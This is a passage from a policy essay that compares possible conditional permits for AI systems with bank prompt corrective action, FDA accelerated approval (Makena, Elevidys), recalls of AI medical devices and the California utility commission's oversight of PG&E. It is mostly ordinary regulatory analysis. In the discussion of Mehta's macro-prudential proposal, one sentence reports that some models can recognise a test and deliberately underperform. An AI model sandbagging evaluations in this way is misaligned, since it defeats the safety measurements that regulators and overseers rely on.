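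There is no clear sign that prompt corrective action reduced losses. Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the insurance fund money. Relative to bank size, these losses were about the same as those from failed banks that had bypassed the process. Loss rates were also higher than in the 1980s, according to preliminary figures. These comparisons are somewhat unfair because the crisis was unusually sudden and severe. They also leave out any bank that the early steps saved, and 198 of the 489 undercapitalised banks did not fail.

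The main problem was that the system relied on a bank's capital as its trigger, and capital falls well after loans go bad and earnings drop. Banks can also delay writing down bad loans, which makes their capital look healthier than it is. GAO tested other measures and found that loan quality and access to ready cash were important predictors of failure. It recommended that regulators consider adding triggers, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed agreed that the system needed changing.

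A trigger based on injuries from an AI system would have the same defect. By the time enough people have been hurt to set it off, near misses will have been accumulating for months. A trigger based on near misses would go off earlier, but it would depend on the company to record them.

### Why a trigger is harder to write for AI

Every bank calculates its capital in money under common accounting rules, but AI has no similar measure. Missed crossing guards, missed tumours and dangerous chatbot advice can't be combined into a single number, and a general-purpose model has no obvious unit of use for calculating a failure rate.

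Counting one specific fault is more promising, but serious failures are so rare that chance strongly affects the count. Suppose a rule suspends any fleet that has three incidents in a month. A fleet that averages one a month, which the regulator considers acceptable, has an 8% chance of reaching three in any given month and a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a year. A fleet three times as dangerous has a 42% chance of avoiding suspension in any given month. Automatic suspension under such an erratic rule would be indefensible. Restricting the fleet for a month while the company explained the incidents would be much easier to defend, because a false alarm would do little harm.

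Companies can also tune a system to the metric in its permit. If the permit counts the missed crossing guards that a van's own software logs, a van that never recognises crossing guards will have a perfect record. Banks that delayed writing down their loans did something similar, but an examiner can revalue the loans from their files. To check a van's record, someone has to review the video or buy the data from another source.

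The system may also change after the regulator has measured it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents, which choose how to reach a goal that a user sets. An agent's behaviour can drift as it interacts with people and other software, so last quarter's results may no longer describe it. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the fact becomes an ineffective way to manage risk. They add that one company may develop a model, another adapt it and a third use it, with none of them understanding the whole. It may therefore be unclear whose permit an agent's failures should count against, whereas a bank's capital belongs to one bank.

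The most detailed current proposal to borrow from banking is Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. It covers advanced models that AI companies use internally, and would tighten controls automatically as risk rises, much as international banking rules require more capital against riskier assets. The controls include isolating a model from networks, limiting the tools it can use and slowing its deployment. Companies whose failure could do the widest damage would face stricter requirements. Mehta proposes three measures to set the controls:

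- *Effective compute-at-risk* estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores from 0 to 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach.
- *Cumulative red-team hours* counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with ordinary outside access, and independent testers count for more.
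- The *alignment robustness score* measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks.

Conditional permits would mostly adjust controls gradually, because a sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. But if a model reached a dangerous level of ability specified in advance, controls would tighten at once. This combination addresses one of the complaints about prompt corrective action in banking, that it relied on a number that changed too late.

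The measures are much less solid than capital. Mehta describes the weights for testers' access as placeholders. A company could buy many hours of unimaginative testing, so Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier testing. Some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, so they may distort the number even if the company is honest.

Another difficulty is that the scheme scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If every company's models became twice as autonomous, the leading model would still score 1 and the others would keep their places below it. Mehta regards this re-anchoring as an advantage and adds other signals to detect a general surge in capabilities. But an absolute scale would be safer for a trigger that is supposed to prevent regulators from getting used to rising risk.

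Mehta proposes the scheme as a voluntary pilot because neither CAISI nor the export-control office that would receive the reports has authority to enforce it. Prompt corrective action binds both banks and regulators, but a company in a voluntary scheme could leave when the numbers meant it had to slow down.

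## What does the FDA's record on drugs and AI medical devices show?

A conditional FDA approval can stay in force for years after the company has failed to meet the condition. Since 1992 the agency has let companies sell some drugs on early evidence, provided they later prove that patients benefit. When companies didn't provide that proof, the drugs usually stayed on sale until the company agreed to withdraw them or the agency finished the long procedure for removing them. The problem is more basic with AI medical devices, because most of them reach hospitals without the manufacturer having to promise any such proof.

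### Permission now, proof later

Under *accelerated approval*, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a *surrogate measure*, such as tumour size, that the agency thinks is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to test whether patients benefit. The FDA grants full approval if they do and can withdraw its permission if they don't.

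Early access to drugs has considerable value. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 uses of drugs outside cancer between 1992 and 2018, and found that accelerated approval brought treatments to patients about four and a half years sooner. Three-quarters of those uses later received full approval.

But once sales begin, the company has less reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly. Suppose a drug earns $300 million a year and has a 40% chance of failing the trial. If failure would end sales immediately, finishing the trial a year later adds $120 million in expected revenue. Success would reassure doctors and insurers, but mostly it would let the company keep selling the drug. *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guideline Recommendations of Cancer Drugs With Accelerated Approval* describes high prices and substantial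 delays in completing confirmatory trials.

A late trial is also a warning sign about the drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer drug uses that eventually got full approval and found that those with little apparent benefit or with safety concerns at the outset tended to take longer to get it.

Accelerated approval, like California's robotaxi permits, has no expiry date. If the company doesn't supply the proof, the drug stays on the market until someone acts to remove it.

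### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in 2011 because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks, which suggested but didn't prove that the babies would be healthier.

The confirmatory trial had begun in 2009 and took nine years. American doctors could already prescribe the drug, so few of their patients wanted to risk getting a placebo, and the researchers recruited about three-quarters of the 1,700 women in other countries. In the results, announced in 2019, about 11% of women gave birth before 35 weeks with or without the drug, and the babies of those who took it were no healthier.

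The FDA's outside advisers then split, voting nine to seven for withdrawal. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, about a year after the vote. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, as the law allowed, and MDedge's *FDA withdraws approval of Makena* reports that it took place in October 2022. Covis, which by then owned the drug, argued that the trial had included too many low-risk women and that Makena might still help Americans at higher risk. The advisers at the hearing voted 14 to 1 against the drug, but the FDA official presiding still gave both sides until March 6, 2023 to submit further arguments.

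The FDA (2023) withdrew Makena and eight generic applications on April 6, 2023, about four years after the trial results and two and a half years after it first proposed to do so (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*).

During the nine years of the trial, nobody knew whether Makena worked, and the trial was at least producing evidence. The last two and a half years are much harder to defend, because very little new evidence emerged while women kept getting weekly injections that probably did nothing for them. No better drug was available, which is a reason to allow a treatment that might work but a weak reason to keep one after a large trial has found no benefit.

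### Cancer drugs whose trials failed

The FDA approves a cancer drug for particular uses, so it can withdraw approval for one use while the drug stays on sale for others. A 2021 BMJ study by Bishal Gyawali and colleagues examined 18 such uses, involving ten drugs, that had received accelerated approval and then failed the main test in their confirmatory trials. Companies had voluntarily withdrawn 11, and the FDA had revoked one, Avastin for breast cancer. The other six were still on the drugs' labels.

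Six of the 11 voluntary withdrawals came in 2021, when the FDA was publicly reviewing approvals of this kind. Some of the trials had failed years earlier. This suggests the companies were responding to the agency's attention at least as much as to the evidence.

Withdrawals have become much more common. By May 2017, about five of the 93 cancer uses with accelerated approval had lost it for lack of proven benefit. By the end of August 2025 the total was 31, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. Of these, 23 had been approved based on trials without a comparison group, and they were withdrawn an average of five years after approval, with a range of 1.3 to 10.1 years. Much of that time was spent running trials to confirm benefit, so the five-year average overstates how long the FDA tolerated a known failure.

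Overdue trials are a clearer sign of weak enforcement. The same study counted 67 cancer drugs in the United States that still had to prove a benefit, and 18 of them had passed their deadline. In China, 4 of 78 had. China's programme is newer, though, so fewer difficult trials may have reached their deadlines there.

Outside cancer, the FDA has very rarely withdrawn a drug for failing to work. One in five of the 86 confirmatory trials in the non-cancer study failed to meet the agency's requirements, but the agency withdrew only one use for lack of efficacy, more than 11 years after approving it. Some uses had several trials, so a single failure didn't always determine whether a use should stay approved.

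### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress tried to fix both the late trials and the slow withdrawals. The FDA may now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress twice a year. To withdraw a drug, the agency no longer has to hold the kind of hearing that Covis got, but it must explain its reasons, offer the company a meeting and a written appeal, and invite public comment.

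The FDA first used the new procedure against Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The process took about seven months from proposal to final decision, compared with 30 for Makena. But the manufacturer had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so it had much less to gain from delay.

It is too early to say whether the trials themselves have become faster. The 18 overdue cancer drugs show that the problem persisted nearly three years after the reform, but many of them may have been approved under the old rules.

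Two drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys, will be a better test of the FDA's resolve. Sarepta Therapeutics sells Amondys 45 and Vyondys 53 under accelerated approval. In their confirmatory trial, treated patients climbed four steps only 0.06 steps per second faster than the others (NeurologyLive, 2026). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 31% of the time. The FDA nevertheless agreed to consider Sarepta's applications for full approval and is due to decide by February 28, 2027. That doesn't commit the agency to approving them, and Sarepta also relies on evidence from ordinary medical practice (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2026). If the FDA grants full approval, though, companies will learn that they can keep a drug on sale after it fails its required trial.

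### What deadlines do to decisions

Congress has put far more time pressure on the FDA to approve drugs than to withdraw them. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency fees, and in return it has aimed to decide on most applications by a deadline. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues examined whether drugs approved just before the deadline proved less safe.

They compared drugs approved in the two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. Drugs in the deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a *boxed warning*, the most prominent safety warning on a label.

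These effects are large but very imprecise. The estimated odds of withdrawal for deadline drugs ranged from 1.3 to 27.8 times those for other drugs. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, the rate for deadline drugs could be anywhere from 2.6% to 36%. FDA staff also disputed the data, arguing that Carpenter's team had misclassified some drugs.

In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues studied the question again with more data. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines led to these problems by cutting short the discussion at the end of a review.

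Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, which could explain part of the pattern even if no one rushed. But they should also be common among drugs approved after the deadline, which were in the comparison group.

Carpenter's findings are a reason to be careful about setting a deadline for withdrawals too, although that would be the obvious response to Makena. An official who runs out of time may choose whichever answer causes less trouble in the short term. If a drug has a determined manufacturer and anxious patients, that answer is probably to keep it on the market. This is another argument for approvals that expire unless the agency renews them.

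### Vioxx and the officials who approved it

The Vioxx scandal raised the suspicion that officials who have approved a drug are poor judges of whether it is hurting people. The FDA approved the painkiller in May 1999. Less than a year later, a large trial showed that patients taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The label didn't carry the trial's findings on heart attacks until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo.

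That November, David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told a Senate committee that the division that approves a drug comes to regard it as its own child and is often the greatest obstacle to dealing with the drug's dangers.

*Drug Safety*, a 2006 GAO report, examined how the FDA divided responsibility for the safety of drugs. The office that approved new drugs also decided what to do if they later proved dangerous. A separate safety office studied reports of harm but could only give advice. The report found that the FDA had no clear process for settling disagreements between the two offices, and that managers did not systematically track what happened to the safety office's recommendations.

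One of the auditors' cases shows the risk of simply handing the decision to the safety staff. In 2002, the safety staff recommended withdrawing Arava, an arthritis drug, because of liver failures. The approving office disagreed, and doctors still prescribe the drug today. The approving office may have been protecting its own decision, or it may have better understood what arthritis patients would lose. An office accountable only for injuries has no reason to count the patients a drug helps, so it would tend to withdraw drugs that should stay on the market.

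In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require companies to run safety studies and change drug labels after approval, but it didn't create an independent drug safety agency. Until then, the FDA often had to negotiate with companies for those studies and label changes.

### Elevidys

In 2025 the FDA had to handle a dangerous drug, Elevidys, under officials who had not approved it and had no reason to defend the approval. Elevidys is Sarepta's one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The agency first approved it in 2023 and gave it full approval a year later for patients who can walk, although the drug had missed the main goal of its trial. Approval for patients who can't walk still depended on a confirmatory trial. Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, had overruled its reviewers to clear the drug. His successor, Vinay Prasad, had harshly criticised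 him for it, according to BioPharma Dive.

By June 2025, two boys who couldn't walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and Sarepta stopped supplying it to such patients in the United States. A 51-year-old man also died after receiving a related Sarepta product in a trial. On July 18 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, including those for boys who can walk, and the company refused. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the request showed that "this FDA takes swift action when patient safety is at risk".

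Sarepta had a serious argument, since all three people who died had been unable to walk and the company said it had seen no new danger in other patients. But when few people have had a treatment, the absence of deaths is only weak evidence that it is safe. If 600 boys have received it and none has died, the true risk of death could still be as high as one in 200. A long pause would also have harmed some boys, because those with Duchenne lose muscle they will not get back.

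The FDA requested, but did not order, that Sarepta suspend US shipments of Elevidys, and the company gave way within days. Sarepta said it needed a productive working relationship with the agency, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*. The FDA had plenty of other ways to hurt the company. On the day of the request, it had also halted some of Sarepta's trials and revoked a special status for the technology behind Elevidys. This somewhat resembles the ladder of sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, except that the FDA's leverage came mostly from its power over Sarepta's other products.

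Ten days after its request, the FDA said that shipments could resume for patients who can walk. It explained that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to Elevidys. But Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* pointed out that this death had not prompted the request, and that the agency did not address the three deaths that had.

By then the agency was under heavy political pressure. Families of boys with Duchenne had objected loudly, and The Wall Street Journal's editorial board had criticised the pause. Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist, had attacked Prasad for his past statements against President Trump. The former senator Rick Santorum had lobbied White House officials, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Top FDA official resigns*. Prasad left the FDA the day after the reversal. Two people familiar with the matter said he had been forced out, according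 to the Associated Press' *Controversial FDA vaccine chief departs agency after less than 3 months*. He returned about two weeks later. In March 2026 the agency announced that he would leave again in April, as BMJ Group's *Vinay Prasad leaves FDA again amid dispute over Huntington’s disease treatment* reports.

The partial resumption may still have been the right decision. It kept the drug from the kind of patients who had died from it and let other patients choose whether to take it, which a careful comparison of harms might well have supported. But the FDA gave no reasoning that anyone could check, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted on the evidence or because of the pressure. Pressure from families and activists isn't regulatory capture unless the company was behind it.

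Elevidys also shows how hard it is to tell concern for reputation from other motives. The FDA turned against the drug within four months of Marks's resignation, which might mean it had been protecting his decision until then. But the deaths were new evidence, and Prasad was also strict with new products. His division had rejected three other companies' gene therapies that same month.

In November 2025, the FDA (2025) removed patients who can't walk from the Elevidys label, added a boxed warning about liver failure and ordered Sarepta to follow 200 treated patients for at least a year. The FDA ordered the study under a power Congress granted it after Vioxx. Doctors should now test patients' livers weekly for at least three months. Sarepta sold $98.1 million worth of Elevidys in the second quarter of 2026, and blamed the narrower label for a fall in sales. It hopes to regain approval for patients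 who can't walk by testing the therapy with a drug that suppresses the immune system, and expects results in early 2027.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Most AI medical devices reach the market with much less evidence than Makena or Elevidys had. Under the usual route, *510(k)*, the manufacturer only has to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which may itself have had little testing. The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI devices, more than three-quarters of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

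*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

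When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. As with cars, a device can stay in use while its recall is open.

Devices with no reported *clinical validation*, meaning a test on patients or their data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. This would work like accelerated approval, but with an expiry date, which accelerated approval lacks. Three years might be a suitable length for such a clearance, because most early recalls would have happened by then. In their data, manufacturers had recalled about 8% of devices within five years, and roughly four-fifths of those within three.

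The link between missing validation and recalls is less certain than it looks. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, largely the same ones. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of machines with built-in AI, against 2.1% of software sold on its own. After allowing for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's chance of recall in its first year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Lee and colleagues had not separated software from machines, so some of the effect they found may come from hardware faults. But Ren and colleagues' method deliberately shrinks uncertain effects, so it may understate the difference.

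Ren and colleagues also collected reports of problems from American and European databases. Their counts show how often a device with a reported problem had no recall:

| Type of problem reported | Devices with a report | Recalled | Not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running of the software | 38 | 11 | 27 |
| Wrong or unexpected output | 26 | 10 | 16 |
| Use other than as the manufacturer expected | 31 | 12 | 19 |

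(Some devices appear in more than one row.) Most devices with reported problems were therefore not recalled. This doesn't prove that they were wrongly allowed to stay in use, because a report may concern a trivial fault or a user's mistake, and a manufacturer can fix software with an update that it never calls a recall. The reports are still a warning sign, because about 30% to 40% of the devices in each row were recalled, compared with under 4% of those without such a report.

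The databases are also incomplete, as 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either one. This is perhaps unsurprising for software that reads scans, because its errors can be harder to notice than a broken surgical drill. A radiologist who trusts the software may never learn that it missed a tumour, and so would not report it.

### Where drugs differ from AI

Drugs are a fairly favourable test of conditional permits because they are easier to judge than most AI systems. Makena was the same substance in 2023 as in 2011, so the results of a trial that ended in 2018 still applied to it. A software company might replace its product several times during a nine-year trial, and the results might then not apply to the version on sale. The law that reformed accelerated approval also allows device makers to get certain software changes approved in advance. This means they don't have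 to file a new application for each of those updates, but it also makes old evidence go out of date faster.

Some AI software can be tested faster than drugs. A hospital can run an updated scan reader on thousands of stored scans in a day and compare its answers with the old version's, but a drug can't be tested on past pregnancies. For AI that works on stored data, a regulator could demand confirmatory evidence within months and would have much less excuse for waiting years.

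A drug trial can also assign patients to treatment or placebo at random, so a difference in results is very probably due to the drug. Robotaxi companies choose where and when their cars drive, which makes comparisons with human drivers less reliable. For a chatbot, it isn't even clear what to measure.

The FDA controls the whole American market for a drug. On the day it withdrew approval of Makena, approval of every generic version ended too. No single agency has that control over robotaxis, and the proposals for FDA-style approval of general-purpose AI models would have to create it from scratch. The FDA's control still has limits, because doctors may prescribe a cancer drug for a use the agency has removed from the label, as long as the drug remains on sale for another use.

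## What do utility commissions show about regulators who want to avoid criticism?

Utility commissions are less willing to challenge a company over its prices when commissioners serve short terms. One plausible reason is that the company can embarrass officials whose tough decisions turn out to be wrong. When the issue is safety, the bigger obstacle is often that the public can't do without the company, so the commission tries to manage it instead of replacing it.

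### What a commission does

American states have commissions to regulate the private companies that supply electricity, gas, water and telephone services. Many of these companies are monopolies in their own areas, so commissions set their prices, mainly through formal *rate reviews* in which the company, the commission's staff and consumer groups present evidence about costs. The usual formula is

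*R* = *O* + *r* × *A*

where *R* is the revenue the company may collect, *O* is its operating expenses, *A* is the value of its assets and *r* is the rate of return the commission considers fair.

An electric company with $600 million in expenses and $4 billion in assets could collect $1 billion a year at a 10% return. If its expenses then fell to $550 million, it would keep the extra $50 million a year until a new review lowered its prices. Companies ask for reviews when their costs rise, but the commission usually has to start the review itself when costs fall.

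A commission can also inspect a utility, fine it and order repairs. It may even have the power to revoke the company's permission to operate, but it can seldom use that power, because each house has only one set of power lines and no rival could take them over by the next morning.

### Why an official might give way

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) explains how a company can get lenient treatment from officials who take no bribes and want to do a good job.

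In the model, a company's costs are either low or high, with equal probability, and only the company knows which. The regulator sees an imperfect signal. She can be tough, by starting a review to cut prices, or generous, by leaving them alone. Toughness is right if costs are low, and generosity is right if they are high. Able regulators read the signal correctly more often than less able ones. Each regulator knows how able she is, but the colleagues and future employers whose opinion she cares about do not. She tries to get as much as possible of

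*W* × (chance of being right) + *δ* × (others' estimate of the chance that she is able)

where *W* is her satisfaction from a good decision and *δ* is how much she cares about her reputation.

Before the regulator decides, the company makes clear what it will publicise. Its best policy is to complain loudly if she is tough when its costs are high, and to stay silent if she is generous when its costs are low. Outsiders therefore learn whether a decision was right only if it was a tough one.

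Suppose that able regulators read the signal about costs correctly 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and that the two types are equally common. If all regulators follow the signal, outsiders will put the chance that a regulator is able at 60% after a tough decision that proves right, 20% after a tough decision that proves wrong, and 50% after a generous decision. A less able regulator who sees signs of low costs can therefore expect a reputation of 44% if she is tough (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%) and a certain 50% if she is generous. An able regulator who sees the same signs can expect 56% from being tough, so she has no reputational reason to be generous.

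The less able regulator still prefers to be right. But if she cares enough about her reputation (in this example, if *δ* is more than about 3.3 times *W*), she will sometimes leave prices alone even though she thinks they are too high. She won't always do so. If less able regulators were never tough, a tough decision would prove that a regulator was able, and she would want to make one. With these numbers, she leaves prices alone against her own judgment at most about 13% of the time, so the bias is fairly small.

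The bias also depends on outsiders hearing about only one kind of mistake. If they heard about both, a less able regulator could not hide her mistakes by being generous, so she would follow the signal. Leaver therefore suggests supporting consumer groups and independent audits, which would expose overly generous decisions.

Accidents can also expose lenient safety decisions, because a town burning down is much more noticeable than a slightly high electricity bill. The model therefore fits safety regulation best in the years before an accident, when the company can complain about an expensive order and nobody can show that leniency was a mistake.

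### What longer terms did to electricity prices

To test the model, Leaver used the length of commissioners' terms to measure how much they cared about their reputations. An official with a short term has less time to enjoy the results of a good decision and will need another job sooner. Longer terms should therefore lead to more reviews when a company's costs are falling. Her version of capture theory, in which companies bribe officials, predicts the opposite, because a long term gives a company and an official more time to build trust.

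In an earlier version of the paper, Leaver (2007) followed 99 private electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. In most states, commissioners served four- or six-year terms throughout, but five states changed the length, including Pennsylvania, which cut it from ten years to five. Leaver estimated how term length affected the chance that a utility would face a review in a given year, allowing for differences in the utility's finances and recent reviews, the commission's other rules, and state politics.

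Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for companies whose operating costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most, as the model predicts. An extra year was also associated with household prices 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver put the saving at about $20 a year per household, but that assumes each used around 30,800 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times the American average. The saving was probably closer to $6.

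The published paper concludes that the data reject capture. The data count against the idea that long terms let companies buy officials, but they don't rule out capture through job offers. A company that might hire an official has the strongest hold over her when she is about to leave, so this kind of capture also predicts that shorter terms will make officials more lenient. George Hilton, who coined the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972, had this kind of capture in mind. Leaver sets the possibility aside because laws had largely prevented officials from taking such jobs. She also accepts that companies may have found threats of criticism cheaper than bribes.

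Experience could also explain the result, since commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn the job. Leaver's best reply is that reviews dropped as soon as states shortened commissioners' terms, before commissioners could have become less experienced. The records also don't consistently show whether the company or the commission asked for a review, but if companies had asked for most of the extra reviews, prices should have risen.

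### Experience and evidence

Commissioners' experience seems to affect their decisions on prices. In *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs*, Fremeth and Holburn (2010) examined 947 price increases and 218 decreases at 190 private electric utilities in 48 states from 1980 to 2000. The average commissioner had been in office for 3.9 years. Where commissioners' average time in office was 2.8 years longer, the chance of a price increase in any year was 2.3 percentage points lower. The chance of a decrease was 1.9 points higher, which is substantial because a utility had only about a 5% chance of a decrease in any year. Commissions with more staff for the size of their state were also more likely to cut prices, but no less likely to raise them.

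Fremeth and Holburn attribute these results to the difficulty of gathering evidence. A company that wants higher prices brings its own evidence, and the commission only has to find the weak points. A commission that wants to cut prices has to build a case that will survive in court, using information that the company mostly controls. In one case, a whistleblower alleged that Duke Energy had understated its regulated income by $124 million between 1998 and 2000, and the North Carolina commission had failed to notice for almost three years.

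State-funded consumer advocates face the same problem. Their presence lowered the chance of a price increase by about 10 percentage points but had no clear effect on the chance of a decrease.

This explanation is simpler than Leaver's and doesn't assume that officials worry about their reputations. But Fremeth and Holburn couldn't observe what commissioners knew, so some of the effect may reflect other differences between experienced and new commissioners. Both explanations probably apply to a regulator that has to prove an AI system still has a fault. Such a regulator needs people who have been there long enough to recognise the fault, and data that doesn't come only from the company.

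### PG&E from San Bruno to the Camp Fire

Both studies are about prices, where a lenient mistake costs each household a few dollars. Regulators also made lenient mistakes about safety at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves nearly 16 million people in northern and central California.

On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying much of a neighbourhood. The company took 95 minutes to stop the gas, according to a background paper by the California Senate (2020). The NTSB's *Pipeline Accident Report* concluded that PG&E's recurring deficiencies were evidence of a systemic problem. Some of these deficiencies, including inaccurate records and delays in shutting off gas, had also contributed to a leak in San Francisco in 1981.

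California's utility commission, the CPUC, had missed the flaws in PG&E's programme for keeping its pipelines sound. According to the NTSB, both the CPUC and the federal government had also exempted existing pipelines from pressure tests that would probably have revealed the defects. The Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion* reports that the investigators said regulators had placed "blind trust" in the company. Up to this point, the commission had failed mainly because it didn't know enough.

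Emails made public in 2014 showed PG&E executives dealing privately with Michael Peevey, the commission's president, and other officials, including over which judge would hear a rate case. State and federal prosecutors investigated possible corruption, and PG&E said the executives accused of improper dealings had left the company, according to KSL's *California regulator*. The emails are much stronger evidence that a company tried to influence its regulator than a commissioner's previous job would be, but they don't show that the contacts caused the failures at San Bruno.

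In its next major decision, in April 2015, the commission imposed $1.6 billion in fines and other penalties on PG&E for the San Bruno explosion. Its new president, Michael Picker, complained that PG&E was so large that its managers and shareholders could disregard penalties. He pointed out that the company's share price had risen 3% after he proposed this one, though investors may simply have feared something worse. That August the commission opened an investigation into PG&E's safety culture and warned that its own traditional enforcement tools might not be preventing accidents.

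Thirteen days later, the Butte Fire started. It killed two people and destroyed 921 buildings. The commission's staff fined PG&E $8.3 million for failing to maintain its lines safely, leaving too little space between a line and a tree, and reporting late. In 2016 a federal jury convicted the company of wilfully violating pipeline safety law and obstructing an official investigation into San Bruno. The court later put the company under an outside monitor.

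In November 2018, a PG&E transmission line started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. The company pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, but it kept its permission to operate throughout.

The commission did consider replacing PG&E. In CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner’s Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2018), Picker asked whether the state should break up the company, turn some or all of it into a public utility, or replace its board. But he would not consider any option viable without a clear legal, financial and technical path to it. He later told Utility Dive that breaking up the company could just produce several boards with the same leadership problems.

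### The safety certificate

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. That July, California created a fund to help utilities pay for wildfires they cause, and a yearly safety certificate for utilities. If a utility with a certificate causes a fire and asks the CPUC to let it charge customers for the cost, the commission presumes that the utility acted reasonably unless someone shows otherwise. The certificate also affects how much the utility must pay back to the fund.

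The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety), which was a division of the CPUC until July 2021, issues the certificates. The California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022) explains that the office must issue a certificate to any utility that meets seven conditions. These include an approved wildfire plan, a safety committee on the utility's board and executive pay that rewards safety. The utility must also be carrying out its current plan, but the office can't refuse a certificate because the utility failed to carry out its previous one.

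The timing makes this worse, because the office's final judgement on whether one utility had done the work in its 2020 plan wasn't due until September 2022, eight months after the matching certificate expired.

In October 2020, PG&E's court-appointed monitor reported that the company had done most of the previous year's extra tree-clearing in the less risky parts of its fire-prone territory. The company had also skipped every enhanced inspection it had planned for transmission towers in the most dangerous areas. The office mentioned these concerns in its letter to PG&E but still issued the certificate, because the company had met the legal minimum.

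Energy Safety's director told the auditor that the certificate was meant to encourage investment in safety, not to punish past failures. That is a fair description of the law, which legislators wrote partly to keep utilities creditworthy. But a utility has less reason to finish each year's safety work if it can get the certificate without doing so.

### Plans with serious deficiencies

The auditor also criticised how the office approved the wildfire plans. In 2020, each of the state's three largest utilities submitted a plan with at least one deficiency in the office's most serious category. None had shown how it used estimates of fire risk to decide where to work. The office approved the plans on condition that the utilities submit corrections. It found all three sets of corrections insufficient but still issued the certificates.

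From 2021 the office made utilities fix critical problems before it approved their plans. But it didn't classify a failure to explain priorities as critical. It approved PG&E's 2021 plan, in which the company promised to strengthen 180 miles of power line, 80% of them in places with a high fire risk, places rebuilding after a fire or places prone to safety blackouts. By November PG&E had strengthened 168 miles, and only 36.5 of them were in high-risk areas. (The promise covered more kinds of place than the monitor's count did, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks.)

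The CPUC's manual called for an audit of every utility district within five years, but from 2016 to 2020 it audited fewer than 70% of the districts that distribute power. A manager explained that staff had been busy investigating wildfires. The commission also didn't use its power to penalise violations its audits uncovered. This resembles the quiet leniency in Leaver's model, although overworked staff might have behaved the same way.

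### Six steps towards losing the licence

When the CPUC approved PG&E's plan to leave bankruptcy in May 2020, it created a special ladder of sanctions for the company. CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process* sets out six steps:

| Step | Examples of what triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too little progress on the wildfire plan | PG&E writes a corrective plan and reports more often |
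| 2 | The corrective plan fails, or apparent mismanagement destroys 1,000 or more buildings | More inspections, and quarterly appearances before the commission |
| 3 | The new plan fails, or PG&E loses its safety certificate | An independent monitor oversees the work |
| 4 | Repeated violations that threaten public safety | A restructuring officer takes charge of the corrective plan |
| 5 | The restructuring officer's plan fails | The commission asks a court for a receiver to run the company |
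| 6 | The receiver can't restore safe service, or the court refuses to appoint one | The commission may revoke PG&E's operating certificate |

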